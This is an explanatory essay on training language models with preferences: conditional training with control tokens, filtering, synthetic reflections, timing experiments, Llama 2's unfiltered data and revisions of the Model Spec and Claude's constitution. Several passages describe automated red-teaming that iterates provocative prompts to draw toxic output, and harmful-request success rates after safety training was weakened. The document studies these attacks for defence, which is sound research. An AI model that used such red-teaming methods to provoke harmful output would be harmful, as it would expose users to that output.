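# Base-model flexibility as an argument against fixing preferences during pretraining

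## How a language model is trained and where preferences can enter

A large language model is a neural network that continues text by assigning a probability to every word that could come next. Developers first train it on a very large corpus, mostly web pages, scientific papers and code, from which it learns language, facts and skills. They then train it on much smaller sets of examples and exercises to turn it into a product, such as an assistant that answers questions and declines some requests. At some point they must also introduce preferences about what the model should and should not write, and they usually do this after training on the large corpus.

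One reason to wait until after pretraining to add preferences is flexibility. A model without built-in preferences can become a customer-service assistant, a tool for spotting hate speech or an aid for novelists, and its developers can change the rules later without repeating pretraining, the most expensive stage. Some researchers think preferences should instead be there from the beginning, because they hold better that way. Judging between these views takes some knowledge of what each stage of training does.

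### The stages of training

Pretraining is the first stage and usually the largest. Software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model has a single task: to predict each token from the ones before it. In the notation of Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, slightly simplified, training raises the sum

log π(x) = Σ log π(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁)

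where x is a document, xₜ is the token at position t, and π is the probability that the model gives. Suppose the model gave a probability of 0.2 to the token that actually came next. That token adds log 0.2, or about −1.6, to the sum; at a probability of 0.9 it would have added about −0.1. After each batch of text the training program shifts the network's weights a little, so that the tokens that really occurred become more probable. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, explain why so plain a task teaches so much: to continue a worked solution of 347 × 28, a model needs a method for long multiplication.

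Midtraining is a shorter stage after pretraining, in which the model still learns to predict the next token, but on selected or synthetic documents. These two stages produce the base model. Post-training is everything done afterwards to turn the base model into a product.

Few developers publish enough to show how the effort divides between the stages. The Allen Institute for AI does, for its Olmo 3 family. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, describe the data for each stage, and Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*, give the computing time in GPU-hours, one GPU-hour being one specialised chip running for an hour. For the 32-billion-parameter "Think" model, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, the figures come to this:

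| Stage | What the model trains on | GPU-hours | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 5.5 trillion tokens of web pages, academic PDFs and code | 1,050,287 | 86% |
| Midtraining | The best pretraining text, plus maths, code, question-answering and instruction data (two runs of 100 billion tokens) | 29,058 | 2.4% |
| Long-context extension | Long documents mixed with midtraining data (100 billion tokens) | 23,497 | 1.9% |
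| Supervised fine-tuning | Example answers with the reasoning written out | 18,070 | 1.5% |
| Preference training | Pairs of answers, one better than the other | 661 | under 0.1% |
| Reinforcement learning | The model's own attempts at maths, code and other prompts | 95,900 | 7.9% |

The last three rows are post-training. Supervised fine-tuning uses next-token prediction again, but on example answers to users' requests. Preference training makes the better answer in each pair more probable relative to the worse one. In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers, a program scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Post-training looks even smaller when measured in text. Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning together involved about 40 billion tokens, less than 1 per cent of the number used in pretraining.

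These shares count only the runs that led to the released model. Morrison and colleagues also added up the failed runs, trial mixtures and parameter searches for the whole Olmo 3 family, and found that this development work took 82 per cent of all GPU time. With it included, pretraining falls to roughly half of the total, midtraining and data mixing rise to 30 per cent, and post-training takes about 21 per cent. The balance also varies between developers. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports just under four weeks of pretraining on 6,144 GPUs and four weeks for the main reinforcement-learning run on about 10,500, so the later stage used about 1.7 times as many GPU-hours. GPU-hours somewhat overstate the computing done in reinforcement learning, since many of the chips may be idle at any moment. In Olmo 3's case, the chips that update the model were idle about three-quarters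 of the time while others generated answers. Even so, it is no longer safe to assume that pretraining uses nearly all the computing.

Olmo 3 also shows what people mean by a flexible base model. The Allen Institute made several products from the same base: Think, Instruct (a quicker chat model), and a set of research models that go straight from the base model to reinforcement learning. The 32-billion-parameter Instruct model took 7,128 GPU-hours beyond the stages it shares with Think, or about 0.6 per cent of the GPU-hours those stages used.

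Where base-model training ends is partly a matter of convention. *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training*, an essay in the newsletter Interconnects, counts midtraining as post-training, whereas *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) treats it as the last tenth of base-model training. The second usage is more convenient here because a preference that enters during midtraining is already in the base model when anyone starts to adapt it.

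### Why a base model repeats the bad with the good

The sum above has no term for truth or decency. If the corpus contains a forum thread in which one user insults another, the model does best by predicting the insult, and if it contains a page claiming that vaccines contain microchips, the model does best by predicting the next false claim. Marks and colleagues compare a base model to an author who has to be able to write every character in a story, since predicting a forum discussion well requires some model of the participants' aims, temper and style, including those of participants who insult others or make false claims.

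A base model reproduces each kind of text roughly as often as the context makes that kind likely, so a polite opening mostly gets a polite continuation. Korbak and colleagues give the example of computer code. After a sloppy opening, a model tends to continue with more sloppy code, even if the user wanted good code, because sloppy code is what usually follows. Before post-training became routine, researchers could also use context to get a passable assistant out of a base model, by placing helpful conversations before the user's question. Marks and colleagues cite one set-up that used fourteen. The weights didn't change, and a different opening would have brought out a different character.

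A base model can fluently write offensive and false text. This ability is a hazard if the model reaches users unmodified, but it is also part of what defenders of flexibility want to keep.

### How a preference becomes a number

To apply a preference to millions of training documents without a person reading them, a developer can use a reward model, a program that scores how well a text meets the preference. A reward model can be a large network trained on human ratings, but Korbak and colleagues used three simpler ones. One counted pieces of personal information, such as phone numbers, per character of text. Another counted breaches of the official style guide for the Python programming language. The third was Detoxify, a small classifier trained on online comments to estimate how likely a text is to be toxic, meaning rude or disrespectful enough to drive people out of a conversation.

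Take a web page of twenty sentences about a quarrel over a bridge, in which one commenter writes: "Everyone from that village is an idiot." A sentence splitter cuts up the page, because Detoxify learned from short texts. Detoxify then takes the sentence on its own and returns a probability that it is toxic, say 0.95. Korbak and colleagues put a minus sign in front, so that a higher number always means a better text, and the insult ends up with a reward of −0.95. Its neighbour, "The council meets again on Tuesday", might come out at −0.01. (The scores are invented, but the procedure is theirs.)

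The score leaves out context that a human reader would use. The classifier sees one sentence at a time, so an insult gets the same −0.95 when a historian quotes it in a study of village feuds. Other developers use finer scales and more than one classifier. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) grade documents from 0 (safe) to 5 (very harmful) with two separate classifiers. They keep the more severe grade to miss as little harmful text as possible, and accept more false alarms as a result.

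### Four things to do with an insult

Once the insult has a score, a developer who wants to act before post-training has four main options.

The oldest method is filtering, which removes low-scored documents from the corpus. Korbak and colleagues average the rewards of all the sentences in a document and drop the document if the average falls below a threshold. With nineteen harmless sentences at −0.01 and the insult at −0.95, the bridge page averages −0.057. A threshold of −0.05 removes the whole page, including the harmless sentences about the bridge, while a threshold of −0.10 keeps the whole page, including the insult. Because the filter keeps or removes whole documents, it discards harmless sentences and lets some harmful ones through.

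Conditional training keeps undesirable text in the training data but labels it. A control token meaning "bad" goes before an insulting sentence, one meaning "good" goes before the sentences around it, and the model still learns to predict all of them. When someone later uses the model, the prompt starts with the "good" token, so the model tends to produce the kind of text that followed that token in training. Korbak and colleagues compared this method with filtering and several others, and judged it the best compromise between clean output and general ability. Maini and colleagues instead put a tag inside passages that may be unsafe. As the model generates text, a search procedure steers it towards continuations that make the tag unlikely to appear.

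A more recent method adds commentary to the training text. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) used a language model to write short first-person reflections, guided by a written list of values, and inserted them into about a tenth of the documents in their corpus. On the bridge page, a reflection after the insult might be that it condemns a whole village for one person's opinion. The model being trained learns to predict both the original page and the reflection. Every document with a harm score of 3 or more received a reflection, and so did an equal volume of harmless text, so that reflections would not appear only in harmful documents. The reflections average 53 tokens and make up about half a per cent of the training text.

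The fourth option leaves the bridge page unchanged and adds new documents that describe good behaviour. Tice and colleagues generated millions of them, written as news articles, research papers, lecture transcripts and science fiction. In each, an AI system faces a high-stakes choice and takes the right course for stated reasons. These documents made up about 1 per cent of the training tokens. The method suits preferences about how an AI should act better than preferences about wording, and it does not directly protect the villagers' honour.

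Some methods fall between these. Maini and colleagues also rewrote harmful pages. For example, they turned a web page showing a postcard of a 1920 lynching in Minnesota into a conversation in which a parent explains the picture to a child. This removes the original wording, as filtering does, but keeps the history. They also used the worst pages to write dialogues in which an assistant refuses a harmful request, and used those dialogues to write essays with a moral lesson.

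Much of the later dispute depends on whether a method removes text or labels it. A model trained on thoroughly filtered text has seen few insults and may be poor at recognising them. Conditional training gives a model as much practice with insults as an ordinary base model gets, and also teaches it which label goes with them. The objection that early preferences leave a model ignorant of harmful text is therefore serious for filtering but much weaker for labels, comments or additional documents, which all leave the original text in place. Filtering has the advantage when the concern is misuse, because labelling instructions for making a nerve agent as "bad" does little to stop the model from learning them.

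### How neutral a base model can be

A preference-neutral base model is one whose training contained no signal about which content its developer wants it to produce. Probably no base model that a company would release today strictly fits this description. Reflection AI filtered harmful content and personal data out of Beam's pretraining corpus. Cohere's *Command A* (2025) describes one round of filtering that removed websites known for sexual content or for the sexual exploitation of children, and another that used a classifier to remove low-quality pages, again including sexual ones. Selecting for quality is also a mild preference, since a model trained on well-written text will tend to write that way. Olmo 3's midtraining goes a little further by including instructions with answers and worked reasoning to prepare the model for post-training.

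Neutrality is therefore a matter of degree. An unfiltered crawl of the web would stand at one end. Models like Beam and Command A stand some way along, because their developers threw out certain material but did not tell the model which of the remaining text to imitate. Korbak and colleagues' conditional models, with a verdict in front of every sentence, are close to the far end. People who defend a neutral base model are in practice defending something like Beam's position on this scale. (Tice and colleagues have a different doubt, which is whether pretraining on human text can ever yield a "relatively neutral substrate", whatever the developer holds back.)

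Developers can build more of their preferences into pretraining, or keep pretraining close to neutral and add their preferences afterwards. The flexibility argument is that they should wait, because rules and products change, some uses need a model that knows harmful text well, and a preference learned in pretraining is expensive to revise. Others would also leave pretraining alone, but because they think post-training can draw the wanted behaviour out of a capable base model by itself, so early preferences would add little. The argument against both positions is that developers should build preferences in from the start, because a model that has imitated unwanted text over trillions of tokens will not fully unlearn it later.

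## The case for preferences from the start of training

By 2023, developers usually pretrained models on whatever text they could get and corrected the results afterwards. Korbak and colleagues argued that this correction comes too late, and researchers who favor setting preferences during pretraining still build on their experiments. They pointed out that each of the usual remedies had a known weakness. Safety filters on a finished model missed a good deal of offensive text. Fine-tuning had to work against models' tendency to retain their training data, which earlier studies had found to be stronger in larger models. Filtering the corpus made models less capable and could make existing social biases worse. They concluded that developers should introduce preferences during pretraining but keep text that violates them in the corpus.

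### How conditional training works

Other researchers had already used the basic idea of conditional training by putting a label, such as the name of the source forum, at the start of each document. Korbak and colleagues found that labeling each sentence worked much better.

Write a document as a series of sentences s₁, s₂ … sₙ (or lines, for computer code). Ordinary pretraining raises

log π(s₁, s₂, …, sₙ)

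which is the sum over tokens given earlier, with the tokens grouped into sentences. With a control token cᵢ before each sentence, conditional training raises

log π(c₁, s₁, …, cₙ, sₙ) = Σ [ log π(cᵢ | all before it) + log π(sᵢ | all before it, cᵢ) ]

The first term in the bracket trains the model to predict which label comes next, and the second trains it to predict what kind of sentence follows each label. The rest of training is unchanged, so a developer can use existing software and only has to prepare the data differently.

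The label cᵢ is "good" if the reward R(sᵢ) is at least a threshold t, and "bad" otherwise. For toxicity, Korbak and colleagues chose a very strict threshold. A sentence counted as good only if Detoxify's estimate of its chance of being toxic was about 0.00056 or less. Only about one sentence in twenty passed, so "bad" in this experiment means little more than "not among the very cleanest". Even "The council meets again on Tuesday", with its invented score of −0.01, would be bad. For personal information and Python style the threshold was zero, so one phone number or one breach of the style guide made a sentence or line bad.

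Why should a label help, when the model still learns to predict every insult? Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable by Design*, give a short formula for a similar case. An ordinary model has to infer from the context what kind of text it is in, and its prediction is an average over the possibilities:

π(next | context) = Σ π(next | context, label) × π(label | context)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a heated forum thread makes a bad sentence 60 per cent likely. At that point, bad sentences contain an insult half the time, and good ones one time in a thousand. The ordinary model then writes an insult with probability 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.001, or about 30 per cent. If the user supplies the label "good", only the rate for good sentences applies, and the probability falls to 0.1 per cent. Without a label, whoever writes the context strongly influences how the model behaves.

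To generate text, Korbak and colleagues gave the model a marker for the start of a document, followed by the "good" token, and let it continue. In the toxicity and personal-information experiments, they set the probability of both control tokens to zero, so only the beginning of each sample carried a label. For Python, they blocked only "bad", let the model write "good" before each new line, and deleted those tokens at the end. During training, they left the label off a random 1 per cent of sentences. This made the models slightly more capable by the paper's main measure, probably because unlabelled text would otherwise have been unlike anything in their training data.

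"Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences" compared conditional training with four other ways of using the same scores. Filtering drops the low-scoring documents and repeats the rest to fill the token budget. Unlikelihood training imitates the good sentences and lowers π(token), the model's probability for each token, in the bad ones by raising log(1 − π(token)). Reward-weighted regression keeps every sentence but multiplies its term in the training objective by exp(R/β), where R is the sentence's reward and β sets how much the reward matters. Advantage-weighted regression first subtracts the model's own running estimate of the reward, so that sentences count for more when they turn out better than expected.

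Reward-weighted regression might do little against toxicity because the model would still learn to imitate toxic text, only less strongly. In that experiment β was 1, so the insult on the bridge page, at −0.95, would get a weight of 0.39, compared with 0.99 for its harmless neighbour.

### What the experiments found

The models were small even for 2023. Each had 124 million parameters, as many as the smallest version of OpenAI's GPT-2, and was trained on 3.32 billion tokens. The text for the toxicity and personal-information experiments came from the Pile, a public collection of web pages, books and papers, and the code came from Python files on GitHub. To measure toxicity, Korbak and colleagues drew 4,096 samples from each model and averaged the toxicity probabilities that Detoxify assigned them. The model given standard training averaged 0.0141 and the one given conditional training averaged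 0.0011, about a thirteenth as much. The score was still falling when training ended.

General ability is harder to measure in such small models. Korbak and colleagues mainly measured how closely each model's probabilities matched those of GPT-3, a far more capable model, on text that GPT-3 had written. For code they used Codex, a related model for programming. This measure favours models trained the way GPT-3 was, as they acknowledge, so it should, if anything, put the alternatives to ordinary pretraining at a disadvantage. Conditional training still gave the best combination of clean output and closeness to GPT-3 for toxicity and Python style. For personal information, no other method beat it on both counts. Filtering produced the tidiest Python, but it reduced general ability the most on both Python and personal information.

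They also fine-tuned the toxicity and personal-information models on eight tasks from GLUE, a set of language-understanding tests that covers things like judging sentiment or deciding whether one sentence follows from another. The average scores were:

| Pretraining method | Toxicity models | Personal-information models |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 72.1 | 72.1 |
| Conditional training | 71.4 | 72.5 |
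| Filtering | 71.0 | 71.4 |
| Unlikelihood | 68.8 | 72.9 |
| Advantage-weighted regression | 66.0 | 72.7 |
| Reward-weighted regression | 58.2 | 70.1 |

A network with random weights and no pretraining scored 53.4, so reward-weighted regression on toxicity lost most of the benefit that pretraining normally provides. Part of this loss may be due to batch size, because the two regression methods used batches sixteen times larger than the other methods did in the toxicity experiment, and so made a sixteenth as many updates. Both did far better in the personal information experiment, where they used ordinary batches. The result for conditional training is clearer, since its scores were less than a point above or below those of standard training.

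Code was the exception. On HumanEval, which tests short programs written by a model, every method that used preferences did worse than standard training when the models had ten attempts at each problem. With a hundred attempts, only filtering caught up. Conditional training did no better here than filtering or the two regression methods, and sometimes did worse. The preference in this experiment was for tidy formatting, which has little to do with whether a program works, so the labels didn't help the model write working programs.

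An average over unprompted samples is weak evidence of how a model responds when someone is trying to provoke it, so Korbak and colleagues also used automated red-teaming. They scored each prompt in a starting pool of provocative prompts by how badly the model responded on average. They then sampled four prompts from the pool, favoring those that had drawn worse responses, and had InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model from OpenAI, write twenty similar ones. They repeated this for ten rounds and ran the whole procedure ten times for each model.

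After ten rounds of attack, the conditional models' average scores for toxicity and personal information were still up to ten times better than those of the standard models. Unlikelihood training scored even better on toxicity but was the weakest of the five on personal information. Every model's scores were still getting worse in the tenth round, so more rounds would have worsened them further.

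The results for conditional training are less favorable on the worst single prompts than on average. The most effective prompt for toxicity produced an average score of 0.96 from the standard model and only 0.16 from the conditional one. But a list of five made-up email addresses drew 0.058 personal details per character from the conditional model, compared with 0.036 for the prompt that worked best on the standard model. The worst Python prompt also scored higher for the conditional model, at 0.71 breaches per character against 0.41. These are only a handful of examples, and the Python score includes the prompt itself, but they suggest that a context pointing strongly toward bad output can override a "good" label.

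### Feedback early or late

This doesn't yet show that preferences have to come early, because a developer could take an ordinary model and introduce the same preference scores at the end. Korbak and colleagues tested this by stopping standard pretraining after 50 or 90 per cent of the tokens and using the scores only for the rest (about 1.6 billion and 330 million tokens, respectively). They tried all five methods this way and tuned the settings separately for each.

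None of the late runs matched conditional training from the start. On personal information, where lower scores are better, the model trained with labels throughout scored 0.0013, compared with 0.0018 for the best late run on half the data and 0.0023 for the best on the last tenth. The late models were also more vulnerable to red-teaming. It took ten rounds to make the fully conditional model perform as badly as a late one did after one round. The advantage of training with labels from the start was smaller on Python style.

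The favoured explanation is the fresh start hypothesis, which holds that a model learns good behaviour more easily than it forgets bad behaviour. A model that has spent most of its training imitating insults has to unlearn the habit, whereas a model trained with labels from the first token never acquires it in quite the same form. Evidence that large models retain their training data while learning new tasks fits this hypothesis, and if retention grows with size, the problem should get worse as models grow. However, those findings come mostly from cases where nothing in the later training pushed the model to forget, whereas fine-tuning against toxicity does.

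The experiment also doesn't separate the effect of starting early from the effect of getting more feedback. The model with labels throughout training had 3.3 billion labelled tokens, twice as many as the model that had labels for half of training and ten times as many as the model that got them only at the end. Korbak and colleagues write that alignment is closely tied to the quantity of feedback. A fairer test would give every model the same number of labelled tokens and vary only when they arrive.

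Late conditional training was also handicapped because an ordinary model has never seen the two control tokens. Adding them to its vocabulary noticeably worsened both its behaviour and its general ability for roughly the first 100 million tokens of training, nearly a third of the shorter run.

On the other hand, the late runs used a larger share of the training budget than was usual at the time. Korbak and colleagues cite other fine-tuning runs that used between 0.1 and 1.6 per cent, and Olmo 3's post-training falls within that range when measured in tokens. If the amount of feedback is what matters, ordinary post-training would be at a larger disadvantage than their experiment shows. This assumes that a token of post-training has no more effect than a token of labelled web text, which is doubtful. A carefully written refusal probably teaches an assistant more about refusing than a random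 sentence with a label in front of it.

The comparison also leaves out reinforcement learning, the method that matters most in practice. All the late runs used supervised learning. Korbak and colleagues tried reinforcement learning with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model, but dropped it because the results were worse than those of supervised fine-tuning. By 2023 reinforcement learning from human feedback was already a standard way to make an assistant, and it now takes up a large part of some training budgets. Their results don't show whether labels in pretraining work better than well-tuned reinforcement learning.

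The results have two other limits. The first is that the model tested was much smaller than current ones such as Olmo 3's larger model, which has about 260 times as many parameters and was pretrained on about 1,650 times as much text. The second is that the same programs labelled the training text and scored the results. If Detoxify misses contempt expressed in polite language, the labels will miss it too, and a model that still produces it will score very well. The thirteenfold drop is therefore a drop in what Detoxify recognises as toxicity. A different classifier or a panel of readers might have found a smaller drop.

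### Labels in plain English

A separate group at the chip company NVIDIA arrived at much the same idea in the same year, with larger models. In *Adding Instructions during Pretraining*, Prabhumoye, Patwary and colleagues (2023) scored 2,000-token passages with Perspective API, a commercial toxicity classifier, and added the result to the start of some passages as ordinary text. One version, called MEDA, used a number, such as "toxicity: 0.1". The other, INST, used a phrase, such as "This is a non-toxic post." The group trained models of 357 million and 1.3 billion parameters, each on two amounts of data.

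The method does not require a judgement on every sentence, because it left 65 per cent of the corpus unlabelled. Only about 4 per cent of passages scored 0.5 or more for toxicity, and nine-tenths of those received a toxic label. About a third scored below 0.1, and in the INST version nine-tenths of those received a non-toxic label.

Each model wrote 25 continuations for each of about 100,000 sentence openings, some of which invite an offensive ending. The main measure was the probability that at least one of the 25 continuations was toxic. With the non-toxic phrase in front of the prompt, INST cut this probability by an average of 61 per cent across the four models. MEDA cut it by 54 per cent, and filtering out the toxic passages cut it by only 17 per cent. Accuracy on five general benchmarks stayed about the same, and the models became slightly better at detecting offensive text.

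Nearly all of the benefit depended on including the phrase in the prompt. Without it, INST reduced the probability of toxic text by only about 7 per cent, so the model's default behaviour had hardly changed. In a side experiment with the smallest model, raw scores to two decimal places were less effective than two fixed values, 0.1 and 0.5. The raw scores reduced toxicity by 7 per cent, and the fixed values reduced it by 36 per cent.

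The method also worked at a larger scale. In an additional run with 8.3 billion parameters, INST cut the probability of toxic text by 69.5 per cent, while filtering cut it by about 20 per cent. That model is 67 times the size of those that Korbak and colleagues used, so the benefit of toxicity labels does not seem limited to small models. But Prabhumoye and colleagues did not train a late-label version for comparison. Instead, they compared INST with a published fine-tuning method. INST reduced toxicity by 60 per cent, and the fine-tuning method had reduced it by 38 per cent in a model of the same size. This comparison is only rough, because the baselines differed and Perspective API changes over time. Prabhumoye and colleagues also used Perspective API for both labelling and testing, as Korbak and colleagues had done with Detoxify. They cite earlier work that found its scores to agree closely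 with human judgements, but warn that it is biased against marginalised groups.

### Larger models since 2023

No one seems to have repeated the original toxicity experiment, which compared early and late labels, on a model of current size. The closest commercial example is PaLM 2, Google's main language model in 2023. Korbak and colleagues mention that Google put control tokens in a fraction of the model's pretraining data, with good results for toxicity. Work from 2025 and 2026 has adopted parts of the idea and changed others.

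In the largest recent test of score labels, *Introspective X Training*, Cui, Lu and colleagues (2026) labelled documents by quality. A language model graded each document on matters such as expertise and factual density, and put one of five labels, from "low" to "high", at the top. The researchers then trained a 7.5-billion-parameter model from scratch, with labels only on the maths and code. The labels raised its average over eight benchmarks from 43.1 to 48.7, its score on a set of school maths problems from 35.8 to 50.2, and its HumanEval score from 32.8 to 37.7. Quality labels therefore appear to be more useful for coding than the Python-style labels of 2023, which had not helped on HumanEval.

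These results answer the worry that conditional training makes a larger model less capable, but they give less support to the claim that labels must come at the start. Cui and colleagues also continued training a 12-billion-parameter model on labelled maths and code after it had seen 18 trillion tokens without labels. The labels still raised its scores, by up to 10.3 points on HumanEval. Quality may be easier to add late than good behaviour, since it doesn't require unlearning bad behaviour in quite the same sense. Still, anyone who holds that the first few trillion tokens fix a model's character has to explain why this kind of label works so well afterwards.

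For safety, the closest larger-scale experiment is by Maini and colleagues, who scattered a tag through harmful passages while pretraining models of 1.7 billion parameters. They compared this with an ordinary model that saw the tag only in fine-tuning. Both were then trained further on maths problems, which tends to weaken safety training. Afterwards, harmful requests succeeded about 8 per cent of the time against the model that had the tag in pretraining, and about 30 per cent against the other. The tag explains only part of this gap, because the first model had also learned from rewritten harmful pages, refusals and moral essays, which alone reduced the rate from 38.8 to 20 per cent.

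Several of the same researchers later studied timing in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026). They used the same tag and rewritten data but introduced them at the start, after 20 per cent of the tokens, or after 60 per cent. The model that had them from the start was the safest only when a search procedure used the tag to steer the output. With ordinary sampling, the base models that got them after 20 or 60 per cent were safer. Sam and colleagues suggest that steering depends on a reliable link between the tag and harmful text, which strengthens with more training, while a model may learn more from other kinds of safety data once it has a grasp of language.

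This complicates the fresh start hypothesis without refuting it. Before the new data arrived, the models that started late had trained only on text that a classifier had rated safe. They had no long history of imitating harmful text, so the experiment never asked them to unlearn one. It does show that "from the start" and "before the damage is done" are different recommendations, and the fresh start argument really supports only the second. (The first-person reflections that Minder and colleagues inserted did change a model's values more when they came from the first token than when they came only in midtraining.)

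Reinforcement learning now offers another way, besides labels, to bring feedback into pretraining. *Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (Tan, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2026) applies it during pretraining to text that the model itself writes. Korbak and colleagues had tried this only as a late correction. The procedure takes a passage from the corpus, keeps the opening, and sets aside the next 128 tokens. A finished model rewrites those tokens if they are unsafe, and the model in training writes its own versions. A judge then compares the candidates, and training favours the best. The procedure leaves the opening unchanged, however unpleasant, so the model practises turning away from bad text, which it couldn't do with a filtered corpus.

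This improved safety by 14.4 per cent relative to standard pretraining in a 1.4-billion-parameter model trained from scratch. Tan and colleagues also applied the method to a model that had already been pretrained, and safety improved by 18.5 per cent. The two figures come from separate set-ups, so they don't show that starting later is better, but they are another sign that an intervention can be useful without starting at the first token. The method also takes much more work than adding a label, because the model has to write text and a judge has to read it throughout training.

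All these methods require the developer to decide in advance what to score. Castillo and colleagues, who favour early control, regard this as a major problem. If a developer picks a few signals and later needs to steer by something else, they write, "we need to restart the whole training pipeline from scratch." They replace the two labels with 844, each for a feature of the coming text that the model should produce or avoid. They found these features by analysing the internal activity of another language model and grouping patterns with similar meanings. The labels enter through a separate part of the network, which the text cannot alter, so that a hostile prompt is less likely to override them.

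The researchers' 3-billion-parameter model followed steering more strongly than a comparable open model steered by prompts or by direct changes to its internal activity, and it kept following the steering better under attack. A 400-million-parameter version also beat a conventional model of the same size that the researchers had trained with a matching recipe. This approach still starts during pretraining but leaves the choice of values until later. Pretraining teaches the model to respond to many kinds of instruction about content, and the developer decides afterwards which ones to give.

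## The case for a preference-neutral base model

Castillo and colleagues trained on hundreds of labels to address the risk of choosing the wrong ones. A simpler approach is to train the base model without labels and add preferences afterwards. Whether this is wise depends on how long a judgement about good text stays right and how many of the model's users agree with it.

### The argument in five steps

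The flexibility argument, reconstructed as four premises and a conclusion, goes like this:

1. A score records what one reward model judged about a text at one date.
2. Pretraining on scored text puts that judgement into the base model's weights, which are expensive to replace.
3. Rules about what a model should write change faster than developers replace base models.
4. Different users need different rules at the same time.
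5. Preferences therefore belong in a stage of training that is cheap to repeat.

An ordinary base model trained on the insult from the bridge page, "Everyone from that village is an idiot," learns that people write such things in quarrels, which will still be true in five years. A model trained with labels also learns the label that Detoxify and a particular threshold gave the sentence. A later classifier or a looser threshold could reverse that label, but the old one would still be in the weights.

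The premises about time (1 and 3) support only delaying the choice of preferences. A developer who decides a month before release can use the newest classifier and the current rules, and these premises give no reason against building them into the model then. They would also no longer support delay if rules and classifiers stopped changing. The premise about users (4) supports keeping disputed preferences out of the base model permanently, because no single verdict on the insult will suit both a children's tutor and a crime novelist, however late the developer decides. It doesn't apply to preferences that nearly everyone can accept, such as a rule against helping to make nerve agents. Both arguments depend on the premise about cost (2), because a wrong choice would hardly matter if weights were cheap to replace.

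Whether midtraining is a suitable place to set preferences depends on why a developer wants to keep them out of pretraining. Midtraining is short, so a developer who worries only that rules go out of date could set preferences there and redo them when necessary. But if the worry is that users disagree, midtraining is no better than the start of pretraining, because every product made from the base model inherits what the model learned there.

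The argument also assumes that preferences work about as well when developers add them after pretraining. If post-training changes a model's behaviour only superficially, being able to repeat it cheaply is much less useful.

### Why Meta left Llama 2's text unfiltered

*Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) gives an unusually direct account of why Meta did little filtering of its pretraining data. Meta released the models both as base models and as a chat assistant. It left out some websites that held a lot of personal information about private individuals, but did no further filtering. It wanted to make the base models usable for more tasks, such as classifying hate speech, and to avoid "accidental demographic erasure", which happens when a filter removes too much text by or about a particular group. It also found that models trained on less heavily filtered text needed fewer examples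 in safety tuning.

Meta reports that a toxicity classifier gave about 0.2 per cent of the English documents a score of 0.5 or higher. The corpus held 2 trillion tokens, about 90 per cent of them English, so if the toxic documents were of average length, they contained some 3.6 billion tokens, more than Korbak and colleagues' models saw in all of their training. Filtering also risks erasure. The word "gay" appears in roughly 1 per cent of the documents, so a filter that wrongly flagged one in five of those would discard about as much harmless text as there was toxic text to find.

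The claim about safety tuning has less evidence to support it. Touvron and colleagues state it as an observation and give no figures for it. They report needing only a few thousand written examples of safe answers before moving on to reinforcement learning, but there is no filtered model of the same size to compare this with.

Touvron and colleagues suspect that their light filtering made the Llama 2 base models more toxic. On ToxiGen, a test of whether models produce hateful text about social groups, between 21 and 26 per cent of the base models' outputs were toxic, compared with 14.5 per cent for the smallest model in the rival Falcon family. They warn that nobody should deploy the base models without substantial safety tuning.

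Meta's wish to serve more tasks corresponds to the premise about different users, and its fear of erasure to the premise that a score is only one classifier's judgement. The passage does not mention that rules might change, and it concerns filtering, not conditional training. In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, one of the three papers the passage cites in support, Korbak and colleagues advised developers to label the text instead of removing it. Meta followed only the advice against removal. Since labels leave the text in place, Meta's reasons count for much less against labelling than against filtering. Meta did not say that developers avoid conditional training for the sake of flexibility, though that is a reasonable inference.

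### How often the rules change

Rules about insults, for example, are hard to fix in advance. Touvron and colleagues reproduce an exchange that an annotator wrote to teach Llama 2 safe behaviour. In it, a user asks for a brutal roast with swearing, and the model declines and recommends constructive feedback. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) uses much the same request to illustrate the opposite rule, that a user who asks for a roast should generally get one because the request outranks a default policy against abuse. This is a difference between two companies, not a change in one rule over time. But a base model that had learned to treat every insult as bad text would have been a better starting point for Meta's assistant than for OpenAI's.

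Some developers now publish a behaviour specification, a written account of how their models should behave. OpenAI's is called the Model Spec, and Anthropic's is called a constitution. The premise about change can be tested against the revisions to these documents. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* announced the first large revision, and its *Model Release Notes* describe most of the later ones. The latest revision appears in Releasebot's copy of those notes, *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*. Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* (2026) explains the company's rewrite of its constitution.

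| Date | Document | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Claude's constitution | First version, a list of standalone principles |
| May 2024 | Model Spec | First version |
| February 2025 | Model Spec | More weight on customising the model and on intellectual freedom |
| September 2025 | Model Spec | A new top level of rules that nobody can override in conversation; principles for agents that act in the world; a more helpful style of refusal |
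| October 2025 | Model Spec | Self-harm guidance extended to delusions and mania; a new section against encouraging isolation or emotional reliance |
| December 2025 | Model Spec | Principles for users aged 13 to 17 |
| January 2026 | Claude's constitution | A long explanation of values and reasons in place of the list |
| August 2026 | Model Spec | More on relationships with teenagers and on false premises; guidance for older models removed |
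| October 2026 | Model Spec | Reorganised around five values; some defaults changed; most detailed style guidance dropped |

That makes at least six revisions of the Model Spec in two and a half years. There may have been more, since OpenAI said in February 2025 that it would stop writing a post about each one. The company aims the document at most three months ahead and says that training can lag behind it.

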